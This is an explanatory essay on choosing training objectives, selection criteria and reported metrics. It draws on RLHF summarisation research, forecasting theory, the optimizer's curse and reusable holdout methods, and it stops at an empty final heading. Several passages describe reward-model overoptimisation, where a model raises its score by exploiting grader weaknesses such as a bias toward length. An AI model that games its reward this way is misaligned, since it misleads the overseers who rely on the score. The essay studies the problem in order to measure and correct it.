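# Should the function you train on also be the function you report?

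## What is trained on, what is reported, and three ways to keep them apart

In machine learning, a developer chooses a function that scores a system's behaviour, and a learning procedure adjusts the system to improve that score. This function is the training objective. The developer later reports how good the finished system is, usually as a number, and the function used to calculate that number is the reported metric. It may be the same as the training objective or quite different. Both differ from the intended goal, which is what the developer or the users want from the system, because any written function captures that goal only in part.

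Practitioners disagree about whether to train on the same function they report. Developers who do may mistake a higher score for a better system, while those who report a different function have to explain why they didn't train on the function that matters.

### A summariser and its scores

A project at the AI company OpenAI illustrates most of the ideas in this section. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a language model (a program that generates text) to write short summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit. They started from a model trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. This training lowered a loss, a number that measures error, which fell as the model gave more probability to the words the human had used. The team objected that such a loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and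 choosing a different synonym.

So they looked for something closer to a judgement of quality. Hired labellers read a post and two summaries and picked the better one. From these choices the team trained a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single score meant to predict what a labeller would prefer. For a post x, a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₀, the reward model's own loss is

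−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

where r is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can stand for the probability that the labeller picks y₁. If the preferred summary scores two points above the other, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points below, the loss is 2.13.

The summariser then went through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The system produces something and receives a number called the reward, and the procedure makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Some attempts have many steps, as when a simulated car drives a route. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define the return as the sum of the rewards along the way, and the learning procedure tries to raise its expected value. The summariser received one reward per finished summary, so in its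 case reward and return coincide. That reward was the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π is the probability that the summariser being trained assigns to the summary y, π₀ is the probability that the original imitating model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages text too different from what the reward model was trained on.

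Practitioners call the whole sequence reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says it arose because many problems have goals that are hard to specify. People can often pick the better of two answers even when they can't write a formula for a good one.

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges, not the reward model, to report their result. Their main figure is a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's output to another's. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the Reddit users 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times the size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43 per cent. Much later work uses a language model as the judge. It receives instructions, a question and two answers, and outputs a verdict. Developers use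 these language-model judges as a cheap substitute for human evaluation, and many, as Lambert notes, also use the verdicts as training data. A grader is anything that scores an output, including a formula, a test suite, a reward model, a language model or a person.

### Training, selecting and reporting

Selection is an easily overlooked step between training and reporting. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the system, and the developer keeps one. Developers choose among settings in the same way, and sometimes among single outputs. The function they use to choose is the selection criterion. Choosing by this criterion is also a form of optimisation, even though the learning procedure never uses it to adjust the system.

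Selection alone can optimize a score quite strongly. In one experiment, Stiennon and colleagues had a model write many summaries of the same post and, without training it further, kept only the summary that a grader scored highest. They tried their reward models as graders, and also ROUGE, an older formula that measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. As the number of summaries to choose from grew, quality as judged by people peaked earlier with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a substantially lower level.

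Training, selection and reporting are also separate jobs in ordinary classification, where a model assigns each example to a category. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied the training loss, the selection criterion and the reported metric independently on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. No selection criterion was best in every case. When the model was selected after a full training run, selecting by the reported metric often did as well as selecting by a loss, or better. When the criterion also decided when to stop training, selecting by the reported metric could do worse, perhaps because accuracy can plateau while the loss is still falling. So even developers who are sure which metric matters can't assume they should use it for training, selection and reporting.

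### Two sources of a flattering score

A system can score above its true performance by luck, because any test covers a limited number of cases and some systems happen to do well on them. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates this with a cartoon about jelly beans and acne. Someone who tests enough colours for a link to acne will find one that passes the usual threshold for significance by chance. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score carries the same risk. If twenty checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60 per cent, and the developer measures each on 400 independent comparisons, the highest measured rate will typically be 64 or 65 per cent by chance alone.

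A score can also be too high because the function rewards the wrong thing. The reward model in the summarising project scored long summaries too generously. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model ranked it higher only 63 per cent of the time. Training or testing on different posts does not remove this bias, because it is in the function itself. Lambert makes a similar distinction between overfitting, where a system does well on the examples it trained on but badly on new examples of the same task, and over-optimisation, where the system does get better at what is measured, but what is measured diverges from the goal.

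Pressure widens that gap. In a 1975 piece about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, traces that wording to a 1997 article by Strathern on audit in British universities.

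For the summariser, the regularity is that summaries with high reward-model scores are usually good. That held for the kinds of summary the labellers had compared, but a strong optimiser searches well outside that range and selects for high scores, whether the summaries are good or bad. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against an early version of their reward model with varying strength, and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which the training objective still improves while the intended goal gets worse.

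### Different data, a different function, a different party

Advice to "evaluate separately" can mean several things, and they protect against different errors.

The most familiar way is to keep the function and change the data. A developer trains a program to sort photographs, then measures its accuracy on held-out data, which are photographs that played no part in training or selection. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, regards this split as the one simple trick on which the whole field depends. Held-out data guard against scores that are high by luck, but they can't reveal that the function is wrong, since the same function does the scoring. They also become less reliable with reuse, because a developer who checks the held-out score after every change and keeps the changes that raise it is selecting on those data.

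Changing the function is just as common, though often for reasons other than caution. Developers usually train classifiers on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer, and then report accuracy, the share of answers that are right. They train on cross-entropy because accuracy changes only when an answer flips, which gives the learning procedure no slope to follow. Cross-entropy can get worse even when accuracy doesn't. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few examples with enormous losses raised the average loss while accuracy held steady or even improved. But both functions use the same labels, so if someone has labelled a photograph wrongly, both count the wrong answer as right. This is a shared error, a mistake that two graders make on the same outputs, so that one cannot expose it in the other. Protecting against a wrong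 function requires a held-out grader, a scoring function with no role in training or selection, and preferably one that makes different mistakes. In experiments, researchers often treat one grader as the truth by design and call it the reference grader, or "gold" grader.

By this standard, the summariser's win rate is only partly independent. Labellers judge it, not the reward model, but the reward model was trained on labellers' choices, so a weakness in their judgement can affect both numbers. A preference for longer summaries is the obvious candidate. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their models' summaries fell by about five percentage points, although their 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65 per cent of comparisons.

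A function can also be untrustworthy even if nobody trained on it. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, agreed with the labellers on about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from the imitative models. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, although that model had not been trained on ROUGE. Its summaries had changed, and word overlap no longer predicted which of them people would like.

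A developer can also hand the measurement to someone else. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, keeps the answers to its test cases so that entrants cannot train on them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred of these competitions. It compares the public ranking, which entrants could check repeatedly while they worked, with the final ranking, for which Kaggle used a separate test set only once. The comparison found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This suggests that luck in the sample did little to inflate the public scores, and it supports letting an outsider hold the answers. It has no bearing on whether the scoring functions measured anything a user would want, because both rankings in a competition used the same function. Comparisons of commercial language models rarely have even this protection. As Lambert points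 out, outsiders cannot know which public tests a lab trained on and which it held out.

### Fooling oneself and fooling others

Self-deception here means falsely believing that a model has improved because of one's own reported number, which is different from misleading others. Lambert mentions rumours that major labs use custom prompts for important benchmarks, and adds that labs often track their progress on evaluations they do not publish. A lab that did both could publish a flattering number while knowing its actual progress. A self-deceived developer believes the number it reports and may well publish every detail.

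An RLHF project before Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarising came close to this. Its labellers rated the model's summaries highly, but its researchers thought similar summaries were fairly poor. If the researchers had relied on the ratings, they would have thought the model had succeeded when, by their own standards, it had not. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers closely and checking their work throughout. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent).

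### The case for separating and the case for matching

A score is evidence of quality only if it would have been lower had the quality been lower. Before training, a high reward-model score meets that condition reasonably well. After training it may not, because training has pushed the score up, and it would be high whether the summariser was good or had hit on a weakness in the reward model. On this view, the optimised score is no longer evidence of quality, and the developer needs another measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that a high reward-model score is not enough and that developers must test the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. How far a second grader corrects the first is a statistical question, and the answer depends heavily on the errors they share.

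People who favour matching the functions argue that if a number is what matters, the system should train on it. Knox and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the return from the true reward should be equivalent to the main metric for evaluating the system. They warn against careless use of shaping rewards, which speed up learning but are not part of what the task is meant to achieve. For example, a penalty for changing lanes may help a simulated car learn tidy driving, but it also discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. The designer may notice that the car learns faster but miss that the best behaviour it can reach is now worse.

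Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a mathematical argument for matching. They say that any evaluation of a model with preference data should give a higher value to an answer the judge is more likely to prefer, and should weight each case by how often it arises. They prove that only win rate meets both conditions, allowing for a rescaling of the preference probabilities, and conclude that developers should either optimise win rate or bring their methods closer to doing so. Statistical theory offers a related argument for fitting a model by the criterion that will judge it. However, the proof takes the judge as given. A win rate from a judge that favours long answers also meets both conditions, and a defender of separation would say that the problem starts with this kind of bias.

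A recent practice in model comparison, called "train-before-test", follows similar thinking. One model may beat another on a benchmark only because its developer trained it on similar tasks, so evaluators first train every model on the task and then compare them. This way, all the models have been openly optimised for the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports the idea but finds that, on reasoning tasks, the usual method of training on worked examples gives comparisons that depend heavily on which examples the evaluators choose.

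Reporting the function you train on also helps readers diagnose failures. If the summariser's win rate is disappointing, the reward model may have been wrong, or training may have failed to raise the reward. Readers can't tell which if the developer publishes only the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath found evidence of the second kind of failure. Methods that optimise win rate directly did worse in practice than their theory would suggest, because the optimisation is hard, and success at optimising predicted performance better than the finer choices about the objective did. Knox and colleagues recommend that developers who use shaping rewards define them separately from the true reward and report the return both with and without them.

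## Statistical theory: when to fit a model by the criterion that will judge it

Economists who make forecasts have argued since the 1960s about whether to match the two functions. For them, the training objective is the criterion used to fit a model to past data, and the reported metric measures the harm done by the model's forecast errors. The two often differ because errors in opposite directions rarely do equal harm. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, points out that arriving ten minutes early for a plane does not have the same consequences as arriving ten minutes late. Most forecasting work nevertheless uses squared error, which treats the two directions alike, largely because it keeps the mathematics simple. A model fitted by squared error estimates the average outcome, so a traveller who used one to decide how much time to allow for the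 journey would often miss the plane.

### The case for a single function

Granger had raised the problem thirty years earlier, in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969). He suggested that forecasters could keep their usual forecast and add a constant to allow for asymmetric costs, which he thought useful though not optimal. Dumitrescu and Hansen (2013), in *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective*, also credit him with the broader idea that, given enough data, estimation and evaluation should use the same criterion. They add that Weiss and Andersen took up the idea in 1984. Weiss (1996), in *Estimating Time Series Models Using the Relevant Cost Function*, used the forecaster's cost function to select the model as well as to estimate it.

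The best-known evidence comes from option pricing. These options give their holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price on a later date, and they are worth more when the asset's price is volatile. The Black-Scholes formula converts volatility into an option price, and traders run it backwards to find the volatility that a market price implies. A common practitioners' method fits a smooth curve to these implied volatilities by least squares, then puts the fitted values back into the formula to get prices. The method therefore minimizes squared errors in volatility, but researchers usually judge it on errors in dollars. Because the formula is curved, errors that average to zero in volatility do not average to zero in dollars.

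Christoffersen and Jacobs (2003), in *The Importance of the Loss Function in Option Valuation*, tested how much this matters on three years of options on the S&P 500 share index. They refitted the curve every day, once on volatility errors and once on dollar errors, and used each version to price later options. One day ahead, the typical error was $0.87 for the version fitted on volatility errors and $0.49 for the one fitted on dollar errors. Twenty days ahead, the errors were $1.44 and $0.98.

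The mismatch also changed which model looked best. A more elaborate model by Heston, fitted on dollar errors, had a typical one-day error of $0.57. On the same contracts, the practitioners' method had an error of $0.84 when fitted on volatility and $0.49 when fitted on dollars, so Heston's model beat the first version and lost to the second. Christoffersen and Jacobs name two earlier papers that reported a new model beating the practitioners' method, but only the new model had been fitted on the metric used to compare them. The researchers had followed standard practice, and it favoured the new model. Held-out data would not prevent this kind of self-deception, which supports the same remedy as "train-before-test", preparing every competitor for the test in the same way.

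Christoffersen and Jacobs describe matching the fitting and evaluation criteria as a rule of thumb, since no general theorem supports it, and one of their results goes against it. At twenty days, the version fitted on dollar errors was slightly better even when they measured the errors in volatility. *Loss Functions in Option Valuation*, a later study of options on Germany's DAX index, confirms their results and supports squared dollar error as a general-purpose choice.

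Matching helped less for Value-at-Risk, a bank's estimate of the loss it should exceed only rarely, such as one day in a hundred. González-Rivera, Lee and Yoldas (2007), in *Optimality of the RiskMetrics VaR model*, examined a popular formula with one adjustable number, which sets how quickly old price movements lose their influence. J.P. Morgan had originally set this number by squared error. The appropriate function for a one-in-a-hundred loss penalizes each unit by which the outcome falls below the forecast 99 times as heavily as each unit above it. Switching to this function sometimes changed the number a great deal, for example from 0.98 to 0.83 for ten-day losses on the NASDAQ share index under one assumption about the data. Yet forecasts for new periods did not improve consistently across nine series of share, currency and bond data, and the gains came mainly where the two estimates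 of the number had been furthest apart. González-Rivera and colleagues suspect that the formula is wrong for many of these series, and that the best value of the number is uncertain and changes over time.

### Announcing the function in advance

Outside forecasters can fit their models to the metric only if they know what it is. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting recommended that whoever commissions forecasts either announce the scoring function beforehand or name the quantity they want, such as the mean, and then score with a function that suits it. A scoring function suits the mean if no other forecast has a better expected score than the mean. Squared error meets this condition, as do infinitely many other functions.

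Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, argues that forecasters should know in advance the exact function that will judge them, not only the quantity to forecast. He proves that all functions suited to the mean rank two forecasters the same way if both have correct models with no estimation error and one knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the function. Suppose the outcome is 4, one forecaster said 2 and another said 7. Squared error gives them 4 and 9, so the first wins. The function y/ŷ − log(y/ŷ) − 1, where y is the outcome and ŷ the forecast, is also suited to the mean, but it gives them 0.31 and 0.13, so the second wins. In forecasts of American inflation, Patton found that professional forecasters did somewhat better than a survey of consumers under squared error, but worse under a function that penalised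 errors in one direction more heavily.

Announcing the criterion early also keeps the person who reports the result from choosing a criterion that favors the answer they want. Economists often estimate a model by picking some features of the data, such as averages and variances, and adjusting the model to reproduce them as closely as possible. *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026) proves that if the model is wrong, then under mild conditions, for any answer a researcher names beforehand, some set of features makes that answer the unique best fit.

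*The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) shows that a researcher who must use a fixed set of features, but can choose how to weight them, can produce a t-statistic of at least √J against any hypothesis. Here J is the J-statistic, a standard measure of how badly the features conflict under the model. If J is 9, the researcher can reach at least 3, well past the usual threshold of about 2. Both papers are about deliberate manipulation, but a researcher who tries several criteria in good faith and keeps the most pleasing result can get a similarly misleading one. Fixing the reported metric beforehand removes the freedom to pick it after seeing the results, whether or not the model is trained on that metric.

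### When a different training objective does better

*How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?* (Hansen and Dumitrescu, 2020) supplies much of the theory that the rule of thumb had lacked. Let Q be the criterion used to judge the result, with higher values better, let X be the available data, and let Y be a new sample of the same size. The forecaster must use X to choose a parameter θ that will make Q(Y, θ) large. The obvious method is to choose the θ that maximises Q(X, θ). Hansen and Dumitrescu call this the innate estimator because it comes from the criterion itself. The alternative is to maximise another function, Q̃(X, θ), while still judging the result by Q.

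With unlimited data, the innate estimator would reach θ\*, the value that maximises the expected Q, and an estimator based on Q̃ would reach the value that maximises the expected Q̃. The criteria are coherent if these two values are the same and incoherent otherwise. Squared error leads to the mean and absolute error to the median, so the two are coherent for a symmetric distribution. They are incoherent for incomes, because a few very rich households pull the mean above the median.

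Their Lemma 3 covers the incoherent case. As the sample size n grows, the innate estimator's lead on new data,

Q(Y, θ̂) − Q(Y, θ̃),

grows without limit and in proportion to n. Here θ̂ is the innate estimate and θ̃ is the other one. The loss on each new observation settles at a fixed amount, so the total keeps rising. Extra data only bring θ̃ closer to the wrong value.

For a coherent criterion the total shortfall from θ\* does not keep growing. Its long-run average is what Hansen and Dumitrescu call the asymptotic criterion risk:

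R(θ̃) = ½ tr{ A Ã⁻¹ B̃ Ã⁻¹ }

A is the curvature of the expected Q at its peak, for one observation. Ã is the same curvature for Q̃, and B̃ measures how much the slope of Q̃ varies between observations. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When θ is a single number, the trace has no effect and the formula becomes ½ · A · (B̃/ò). Here B̃/ò is the variance of the estimate multiplied by the sample size, and A determines how much the expected Q falls when the estimate misses θ\*. The innate estimator's risk is ½ B/A, where B is defined for Q as B̃ is for Q̃.

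A different training objective can therefore do better if its estimates target the same value but vary less. Hansen and Dumitrescu prove that the best choice comes from maximum likelihood, which assumes a family of probability distributions and picks the member that makes the observed data most probable. The forecaster then finds the θ that would maximise Q if that distribution were true. If the assumed family contains the true distribution, this likelihood-based estimator has a risk no higher than that of the innate estimator or any other coherent estimator of the same general type. The proof relies on the Cramér-Rao bound, a classical lower limit on the variance of an estimate, which maximum likelihood reaches in large samples.

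### An example with normal data

Hansen and Dumitrescu illustrate this with a forecast that consists of a single number θ. If the outcome is X and the error is u = X − θ, the score is

q(u) = u − exp(u).

The score is highest when the error is zero. A forecast that is 3 too high loses about 2 points, but one that is 3 too low loses about 16. The expected score is E[X] − θ − exp(−θ) E[exp(X)]. Setting its slope with respect to θ equal to zero gives the best forecast:

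θ\* = log E[exp(X)]

The innate estimator replaces the expectation with a sample average, so θ̂ = log[(1/n) Σ exp(Xᵢ)].

If X is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then θ\* = μ + σ²/2. The likelihood-based estimator is therefore the sample mean plus half the sample variance. This is close to Granger's suggestion to add a constant to the usual forecast, except that here the constant comes from a model.

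The curvature A equals 1 here, so each risk is half the scaled variance of the estimate. This is ½(exp(σ²) − 1) for the innate estimator and ½(σ² + σ⁴/2) for the likelihood-based estimator, where the σ² term comes from estimating the mean and the σ⁴/2 term from estimating the variance.

| Variance of the data, σ² | Innate risk | Likelihood-based risk | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.99 |
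| 1 | 0.859 | 0.750 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 26.8 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

The innate estimator does badly at high variance because it averages exp(X), and a few large observations dominate that average. When σ² is 4, an observation two standard deviations above the mean counts about 55 times as much as one at the mean. The likelihood-based estimator uses the rest of the data to estimate how common such observations should be. Its advantage shrinks as the sample gets smaller. When Hansen and Dumitrescu simulated a rescaled version of the σ² = 4 case, the ratio was 0.35 with 1,000 observations and 0.56 with 100.

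### When the model is wrong

Now suppose that X is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so the normal formula gives 0 + ½ = 0.5. The correct value of θ is the logarithm of the average of exp(1) and exp(−1), which is log cosh 1, or about 0.434. More data will improve the estimates of the mean and variance, but the forecast will still approach 0.5, because the formula that converts them to θ is valid only for normal data.

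An error of 0.066 adds only about 0.002 points to the loss on any one forecast, but it adds about 2 points over a thousand forecasts and about 2,100 over a million. The innate estimator's expected total loss stays near 0.29 at either size, if it has as many observations to learn from as it has to forecast. The same training objective that was the best available under one assumption is incoherent under another.

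Real data usually depart from a model less sharply. Hansen and Dumitrescu also drew samples of 200 observations from a skewed distribution with heavier tails than the normal, keeping the same scoring function and a variance of 1. They varied how far the distribution was from normal and recorded how often the Jarque-Bera test, a standard check, would reject normality at each setting.

| Departure from normality | Likelihood-based risk divided by innate risk | Samples in which the test rejects normality |
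|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 48% |
| 2 | 2.26 | 81% |
| 3 | 6.58 | nearly 100% |

In the middle row, the likelihood-based estimator has 45 per cent more risk, but a forecaster who tests for normality will miss the problem about half the time. A more sensitive test would not solve this, because it would also flag small departures from normality, where the likelihood-based estimator is still better. Hansen and Dumitrescu suggest comparing the two estimates directly, since a large gap between them indicates the kind of error that matters for Q. A forecaster can also score both methods by Q on enough new data to see which did better.

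They found the same trade-off in forecasts of share-price volatility. They fitted models to data from 2005 to 2012 and tested them on the following five years, forecasting up to 22 trading days ahead. The direct method fits the model separately for each horizon, using the criterion that will be used to evaluate it. The iterated method fits a one-day model by likelihood and applies it repeatedly to forecast later days. With two crude models, the direct method nearly always did better. With a richer model, the result depended on the scoring function, and under the most lopsided one the iterated method was significantly better at every horizon beyond one day. So whether an imperfect model is good enough can depend on the metric.

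The likelihood approach also has a practical advantage. A forecaster who estimates the whole distribution of outcomes can derive a forecast for any cost function, as Granger noted, whereas the innate estimator needs refitting whenever the metric changes. What to optimise when the model may be wrong is still an open question. *Misspecification Averse Estimation* (2026) cites several recent answers, each based on a different objective, and notes that the choice of objective substantively changes the resulting method.

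### Why classifiers train on one function and report another

The most familiar case of using two functions is classification, where nearly everyone trains with cross-entropy as a substitute for accuracy. Statisticians call such a substitute a surrogate loss. Reinforcement-learning developers add shaping rewards for a similar reason. The function González-Rivera and colleagues preferred is also hard to train on, though less so than accuracy, because it has a kink where its slope is undefined. They had only one parameter to set, so they tried 99 values, which nobody can do with the millions of parameters in a large neural network.

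In 2006, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked out when minimizing a surrogate loss also minimizes the error rate. Suppose a photograph with certain features shows a cat with probability p. The most accurate answer is "cat" whenever p is above one half. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's stated probability is exactly p, and a model that states p will also give the most accurate answer. They also proved bounds on how far a model can be from the best possible error rate, given how far it is from the best possible surrogate loss. For two-class cross-entropy measured with natural logarithms, a model within 0.005 of the best possible loss has an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible.

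That guarantee is loose, and it compares the model with the best conceivable classifier. If the model is too simple to get near the right probabilities, the version with the lowest cross-entropy may not be the most accurate one. Minimizing cross-entropy might use the model's limited flexibility to improve probabilities far from one half, where no answer would change. As with the normal formula, this incoherence arises because the model cannot represent the truth.

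### What the theory takes for granted

Hansen and Dumitrescu evaluate Q on new data, and their conclusions depend on it. The innate estimator picks the θ that scores highest on the training sample, so its score there is too high. In large samples, it beats θ\* by ½ B/A on average on the training sample and falls short of θ\* by the same amount on new data. In the example with σ² = 1, a forecaster who reported the training score would overstate the total by about 1.7 points. Scoring on held-out data removes this overstatement. Per observation, it shrinks from 0.017 points with 100 observations to 0.0017 with 1,000.

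The theory also assumes that Q is what the forecaster wants. This is reasonable for a trader who loses money, but less so for a developer who reports a reward model's score, which may be biased towards long summaries. If it is, training on the score is the innate method for the score but an incoherent one for the intended goal. Lemma 3 then counts against matching, because the shortfall on each summary does not shrink with more data.

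## Statistical theory: how much a second grader corrects an optimised score

A forecaster can score a forecast against the outcome, but developers of summarisers and chatbots can rarely measure their intended goal so directly. They have several imperfect graders, and can select on one and report the score from another. How much closer this brings the reported score to the truth depends mainly on whether the two graders make the same mistakes.

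### Picking the best of n

Suppose a developer has n checkpoints, keeps the one that a first grader scores highest, and reports a second grader's score for it. Checkpoint quality, q, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first grader gives the score q + e₁, and the second gives q + e₂. Both errors are normal with mean 0 and variance s², and neither depends on q. Their correlation is ρ, which is 0 if the two graders' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

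Let m be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 100, m is about 2.51. The first grader's scores have variance 1 + s², so the winning score is on average

m√(1 + s²)

Some of this is quality and some is error. With normal variables, each contributes to an unusually high score in proportion to its variance, so quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + s²) and error for the rest. On average, then:

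true quality of the winner = m/√(1 + s²)

inflation on the first grader = s²m/√(1 + s²)

The second grader played no part in the choice. But when the first grader errs by some amount, the second errs on average by ρ times as much, so its inflation is

ρs²m/√(1 + s²)

If s = 1, quality and error vary equally. Of 100 checkpoints, the one the first grader scores highest then gets 3.55 on average, but its true quality averages 1.77. A second grader with ρ = 0 also gives it 1.77 on average, while one with ρ = 0.75 gives it 3.10.

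| Checkpoints, n | m | First grader | True quality | Second grader, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.01 |

The gap between the two graders' scores is only a share 1 − ρ of the amount by which selection inflated the first score. When the scores are 3.55 and 3.10, the actual inflation is 1.77, but a developer who took the gap as the inflation would estimate it at about 0.45. A small gap can mean that the first score was nearly right or that the graders share most of their errors.

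In every row of the table, the winner is better than average, and the developer is wrong only about how much better. The outcome is worse if all 100 checkpoints are equally good, because the winner is then no better than the rest. The first grader still scores it 2.51 points above average, and the second, with ρ = 0.75, scores it 1.88 points above, which is three quarters of the false improvement.

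Even if the second grader's errors are unrelated to the first's, its scores are right only on average. Its score for any single winner still has an error with standard deviation s, so in the first example that score could easily be 0.8 or 2.8 instead of 1.77.

### New data or a new function

Retesting the winner with the same function on new data also removes some of the inflation. Suppose the first grader is a language-model judge that scores each checkpoint's answers to a few hundred questions. If a checkpoint won partly because it happened to get questions it was good at, its score will probably fall on new ones. But the judge may also favour long answers, like the summariser's reward model, and new questions would not remove that bias.

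Let r be the share of the first grader's error variance that repeats in this way, and treat the rest as fresh noise. The old and new errors then have correlation r, so a share r of the inflation remains in the new score. With a second function, the remaining share is ρ. Changing the function helps more than changing the data only if ρ is less than r.

In the example with 100 checkpoints, if half the error variance repeats, the same judge gives the winner 2.66 on new questions, which is closer to the truth than the 3.10 from a different grader with ρ = 0.75. If nine tenths repeats, the same judge gives 3.37, so the different grader is the better check.

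A developer can also change both the grader and the questions. Suppose half of each grader's error variance repeats on new questions, and the repeatable parts have a correlation of 0.8. If the second grader scores new questions, the noise parts are uncorrelated, so ρ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it scores the old answers instead, and the noise parts have a correlation of 0.5, ρ is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. That is worse than keeping the first grader and changing only the questions, which gives a ρ of 0.5. Someone who selects an image classifier by cross-entropy and then reports accuracy on the same photographs risks this mistake.

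A longer test reduces noise but not a grader's preference for long answers. With enough questions, r therefore approaches 1, and new data can remove hardly any of the inflation.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this inflation the optimizer's curse, after the title of a paper by Smith and Winkler (2006). *The Optimizer's Curse* gives an example of choosing between three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates are unbiased and independent, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest will average 0.85. Whoever picks that option should therefore expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate.

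The expected disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the winner is then more often the best one. If each option is better than the next by one standard deviation of the estimates, the analyst picks the best 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At a separation of two standard deviations, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), who found that a simulation error had made the disappointment figures in the original paper much too small.

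They recommend a Bayesian adjustment called shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected before seeing it. In the checkpoint example with s = 1, shrinkage halves every score, so the winner's 3.55 becomes the correct 1.77. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies shrinkage to experiments that compare a treatment with a control, where the usual estimate is biased if analysts look only at selected results.

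Shrinkage needs no second grader, but it needs an estimate of the error variance. A developer can estimate the noise by repeating the test on different questions, but this won't reveal an error that is the same every time. If half of the error variance repeats, the developer will mistake that half for real differences in quality and multiply the scores by 0.75 instead of 0.5. The winner's score becomes 2.66, which is what the same judge would give on new questions. Shrinkage based on repeated tests can therefore replace new data, but it can't replace grading with a different function.

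### How reuse spoils a held-out grader

A held-out grader gives this protection only while nobody uses it to choose between models. Suppose a developer uses it to compare ten equally good models, and each measurement has a standard error of one point. The top scorer will look, on average, about 1.5 points better than it is.

The damage can be greater when each test guides the next step. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, shows this with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50 per cent accuracy on new data. A simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Each attribute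 had passed the second check by luck, and together they gave the classifier over 63 per cent accuracy on the held-out examples, but only about 50 per cent on fresh data.

This analyst checked every step against held-out data, as textbooks advise, but the usual guarantee for a held-out score applies only to a model chosen without looking at those data. One remedy is to settle the whole analysis in advance, as researchers do when they preregister a study, but Hardt considers this too restrictive for most modern data analysis, where analysts use each result to choose the next question.

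Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout instead. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, it works as follows:

1. It calculates the answer on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the training answer was about right.
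3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The method borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. The noise keeps the analyst from learning the peculiarities of individual held-out examples, and so from fitting a model to them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst doesn't overfit the training data too often.

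In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about four percentage points of the true accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) adapted the idea to the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, in a version that organisers can use without tuning.

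### Why reused test sets have done little harm

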